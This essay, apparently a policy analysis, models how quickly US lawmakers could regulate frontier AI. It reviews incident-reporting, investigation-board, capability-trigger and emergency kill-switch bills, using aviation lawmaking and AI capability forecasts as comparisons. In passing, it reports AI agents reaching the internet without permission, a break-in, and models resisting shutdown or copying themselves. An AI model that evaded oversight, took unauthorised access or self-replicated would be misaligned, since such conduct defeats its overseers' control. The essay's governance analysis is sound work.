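A deadly accident doesn't guarantee a quick law, even when the cause is known, the necessary technology exists and nearly everyone in Congress wants a law. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. That December the Senate unanimously passed a bill that would have required aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions. The House rejected it by one vote under a fast-track procedure that needs a two-thirds majority, then passed its own bill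 396–10 in April 2026. In July, 18 months after the collision, the two chambers were still negotiating, as Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*.

Rules also take time to come into force. The House aviation bill sets a 2031 deadline for installing collision-prevention equipment on most military aircraft. Jennifer Homendy, head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says in Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash* (2026) that some measures in the Senate bill could start immediately, while others would have to wait for the aviation regulator to write rules.

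Staffing is easy to forget because it doesn't require a vote on AI. The AI Kill Switch Act relies on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, which would have 90 days to write the first rules. MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats* reports that CISA had roughly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025.

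The table uses invented but plausible figures for one law, in months. Staffing counts only the time left over after the other parts.

| Part | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 | 1 |
| Drafting | 4 | 0 |
| Passage | 9 | 7 |
| Entry into force | 6 | 3 |
| Staffing | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 12 |

Preparation removes the drafting time altogether but shortens passage only slightly, since a finished bill still needs votes.

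### What AI does in the meantime

METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

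Over a two-year regulatory lag, the horizon would grow about 13-fold at the slowest of these rates, 64-fold if it doubled every four months, and nearly 300-fold at the fastest. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Doubling every four months for two years would take that to 768 hours, or 19 working weeks. At the same rate, cutting the lag to one year would reduce the growth from 64-fold to 8-fold.

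These are extrapolations. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't yet confirm that the trend is continuing. A correction it made in March 2026 also lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Horizon length doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, but longer horizons suggest that a rule based on what agents could do in July 2026 may first apply to much more capable ones.

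Forecasts of general AI differ by decades, partly because forecasters answer different questions. In late July 2026, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first must pass a fixed set of tests, while the second must also be able to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for its expert panel and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. Its definition is stricter, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assume such AI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought about 80% likely.

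None of these dates is a deadline for regulation, because an AI system that can't assemble a model car might still be able to attack a power grid, and a system that meets the strictest definition might be safe. But someone who has to choose a deadline could reasonably pick 2030 or 2036, and the choice greatly affects the accident-driven route.

### The chance of getting rules in time

Suppose that usable incidents, meaning ones serious enough to move politicians and small enough to survive, arrive at random at an average rate of r a year. Each leads to adequate rules with probability q, so incidents that lead to adequate rules arrive at a rate of r × q. The rules take L years to come into force. To have them within D years, the incident that produces them must happen in the first D − L years. For events that arrive at random, the chance of none in that period is exp(−rq(D − L)), where exp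 is the exponential function. The chance of having rules in time is therefore

1 − exp(−rq(D − L)).

The calculation uses r = 0.3 usable incidents a year, or one every three years and four months, and starts from the end of 2026. These inputs are guesses, so the results are useful mainly for comparison.

| Case | q | L | Rules by end of 2030 (D = 4) | Rules by end of 2036 (D = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
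| No preparation | 0.3 | 2 years | 16% | 51% |
| Faster rules only | 0.3 | 1 year | 24% | 56% |
| Better odds of adequate rules only | 0.6 | 2 years | 30% | 76% |
| Both | 0.6 | 1 year | 42% | 80% |

Speed matters more when the deadline is close. Saving a year extends the period in which an accident could still lead to rules in time from two years to three if the deadline is 2030, but only from eight to nine if it is 2036. If the deadline is Metaculus's date of August 2028, rules made without preparation would take longer to arrive than the time remaining, so the chance of an accident leading to rules in time is zero. Preparation raises it to about 11%.

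The chance that ordinary politics produces rules in time also depends on the deadline. Suppose each two-year Congress has a 20% chance of passing adequate rules without an accident, and the rules need a year to take effect. That leaves one and a half Congresses to pass them in time for 2030, a chance of about 28%, and four and a half in time for 2036, a chance of about 63%. Adding the prepared version of the accident-driven route raises these chances to 58% and 93%. Those totals are too high because they treat the two routes as independent, when a hostile president could veto both kinds of bill. Still, anyone who works on only one route gives up a good part of the chance of having adequate rules in time.

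The model leaves out accidents too large to recover from. Suppose these happen at a rate of 0.05 a year, and rules count only if they are in force before the first one. The chance of having rules by 2036 then falls from 51% to 39% without preparation and from 80% to 65% with it. Accident rates may also rise as companies give more capable agents more access. More incidents would then reveal problems, but a larger share of them might be impossible to recover from.

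The model also treats q and L as separate, although a slow process makes failure more likely. Public attention fades while a committee waits for a draft, so the year that preparation saves should also improve the odds that the law passes. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that an adequate rule stays adequate. A rule aimed at agents in test environments may do nothing about an engineered pathogen, and Congress may not return to the subject for years.

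### Bills that are ready to introduce

A mixed strategy means pursuing ordinary legislation now while preparing for an accident. The part that takes the least effort is drafting bill text in advance, so that sponsors can introduce it within days of an accident, before Congress loses interest. The kill switch bill is the best recent example.

The bill also fitted the accident badly, because its exclusion for tests would probably have covered the break-in, and the sponsors did not change the exclusion before introducing the bill. If Congress had passed it that week, the law would have been hasty even though its drafters had not rushed.

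Publishing drafts early gives critics time to find such faults. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that Obernolte and Trahan cut the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours between the June draft and the July bill. Drafters could also check which real incidents each bill would have covered. An expiry date would help with whatever they miss, because Congress would have to revisit the law.

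AI companies also draft bills. Anthropic has privately shared one with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require outside reviews and incident reports but override some state laws on the same subjects. If campaigners have no bill ready after the next accident, a developer's draft may be the only complete one available.

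### Incident reports with defined events and deadlines

A duty to report incidents helps detect problems sooner, and if it covers near misses, it can reveal them before anyone is hurt. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, reportable events include a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and evidence that it can speed up the development of stronger systems. Developers would have seven days from discovery to report. The Commerce Department would then have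 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases.

This might have mattered in 2026, when an OpenAI team saw in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. If that counted as an attempt to evade oversight, the department would have heard about it by early June, about a month before the break-in. The FRONTIER Act might also have covered it, because loss of control is one of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require no harm. According to the official summary, the exclusion for tests applies only to deception.

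The usual objection is that officials will receive more reports than they can handle and will misread them. A rise in reports can mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it, or that journalists have become interested. Abraham and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with statistical models and concluded that the models alone were inadequate. They recommend that experts use the data to place each type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", much as health agencies describe an epidemic before they have complete counts. Their best data came from California, which requires companies testing self-driving cars to report both collisions and miles driven.

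Short deadlines also produce incomplete reports, since a company may not know within three days why its agents misbehaved. Moran's bill deals with this by letting developers file a first notice and add details later. But the deadline only starts running when a developer discovers an incident, so the law would also need to require developers to search for them.

### A standing investigation board

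OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face break-in for six days, but it could have refused. Critics say companies have a conflict of interest when they investigate themselves, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. In aviation, the NTSB doesn't need an airline's consent to investigate an accident. It looks for causes, publishes what it finds and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. Because it doesn't decide who is liable, witnesses have less reason to hide what happened.

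Two bills would create something similar for AI. Senator Ed Markey's bill would set up a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, with five members appointed by the president, that could demand evidence. The board would also publish its findings and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. In November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres proposed a board within CISA that would need a majority vote to open an investigation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports.

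Markey's version has the better structure. A board inside CISA would struggle to investigate CISA, whereas the NTSB was free to conclude that the aviation regulator's failures led to the 2025 collision. The NTSB started inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, and Congress made it fully independent in 1974. Legal independence also protects a board from being quietly abolished. The Department of Homeland Security's Cyber Safety Review Board began in 2022, but the new administration dismissed its members in January 2025 while they were investigating a Chinese hacking campaign.

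The main objection is that people can ignore a board that can only make recommendations. The NTSB has recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry the receiving equipment at issue in the 2025 collision, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). An investigation can also delay a law. Sam Graves, who chairs the House transport committee, waited to decide what to do until the final report came out, a year after the collision.

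A board can reduce both problems. It can publish urgent recommendations early, as the NTSB often does, and Congress can require the regulator to adopt each recommendation or explain its refusal by a fixed date. Homendy suggested a stronger law that would order the responsible bodies to carry out the recommendations in her board's report. Even without either requirement, a trusted investigator makes it harder to pass off a weak law as a strong one. When House leaders claimed that their bill addressed the NTSB's recommendations, the board published a side-by-side comparison and refused to support the bill.

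### Triggers that officials can update

A capability trigger would let Congress vote on a strict rule before it is needed. Most current bills use the cost or amount of computing instead, and each measure goes out of date in a different way.

Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says that under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but only Congress could approve it. The FRONTIER Act lets an official change its thresholds by rule, but only upwards, according to the summary, so the official could release developers from the law but not bring more in. The kill switch bill covers systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum buys a more powerful model, so the bill would cover less unless officials corrected the definition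 in their yearly review.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that governments be able to replace a measure as well as adjust its value. One possible replacement is an agent's permissions. Gleb Tsipursky argues in Common Dreams that safeguards should depend on what an agent is allowed to do. An agent that can run code, spend money or enter a company's live systems would need stricter controls than one that summarises memos. Regulators can check permissions more easily than intelligence. But this approach would have worked poorly in July, when the agents got access that nobody had given them, so permissions can supplement a capability test but not replace it.

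Industry can object that officials will set triggers too early, on thin evidence. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that early action on limited information can be better than later action on good information. For example, closing a border works best before a disease has spread, when the least is known about it. The comparison is fair for AI systems that spread or cause failures in other systems, but weaker for harms that officials can still reverse after they understand them.

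Understaffing is a further risk. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency examine powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by 30, and the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This rule protects companies from endless delay, but it would also let a president or Congress turn a mandatory review into an automatic approval by not paying for reviewers.

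### Limited emergency powers

An emergency power lets officials act without waiting for a new law, as they did by using export controls against Anthropic's Fable. Three proposals would create an emergency power designed for AI.

| Proposal | What officials must show | Who can stop the model | How the developer can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Commerce secretary | Fast hearing, then federal court |
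| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Homeland security secretary | Petition within 48 hours, then federal appeals court |
| Anthropic's draft | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Before the judge |

The kill switch power depends on an incident, so it belongs to the accident-driven route even if Congress creates it beforehand. The FRONTIER Act's power does not require an incident, because the secretary could act on evidence from an auditor, who must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. Anthropic's draft is the most cautious, since a judge would have to agree first. That protects developers well, but a model that is copying itself onto other computers could spread further before the hearing.

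A president could abuse such a power to punish a developer he dislikes, or threaten to use it to win a favour. The FRONTIER Act has several defences against this. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the secretary must make a new finding to renew it. The government has to justify the order at any hearing, and Congress receives a copy of every order. The AI Kill Switch Act has weaker limits. Its orders have no expiry date and stay in force during an appeal, and a developer's petition fails if the secretary does not answer it within five days. But the order must be proportionate to the incident, and officials would not control the switch themselves or have direct access to a developer's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

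Refusing to create an emergency power wouldn't prevent abuse either, because presidents can already use laws written for other purposes. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own procedure. If the government obeyed the law, developers might be safer from arbitrary action than they are now. The act's time limits also look long enough for some repairs, since OpenAI secured its systems within 11 days of the September incident. If a developer couldn't fix a model in 45 days, the secretary would need the evidence required for a final order.

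### Whether preparation makes people complacent

Prepared measures could weaken support for stronger ones, as any modest law can. The risk is greatest if the prepared measures look stronger than they are, which is likely when nobody has used them.

Drills would help because, under the kill switch bill, officials would check only after a real emergency that a developer had obeyed an order. American nuclear plants hold a full emergency exercise every two years, with federal evaluators watching. An AI agency could likewise order a developer, without warning, to shut down a model, then time the response and publish the result. A failed drill would give campaigners some of the evidence they would otherwise get only from an accident.
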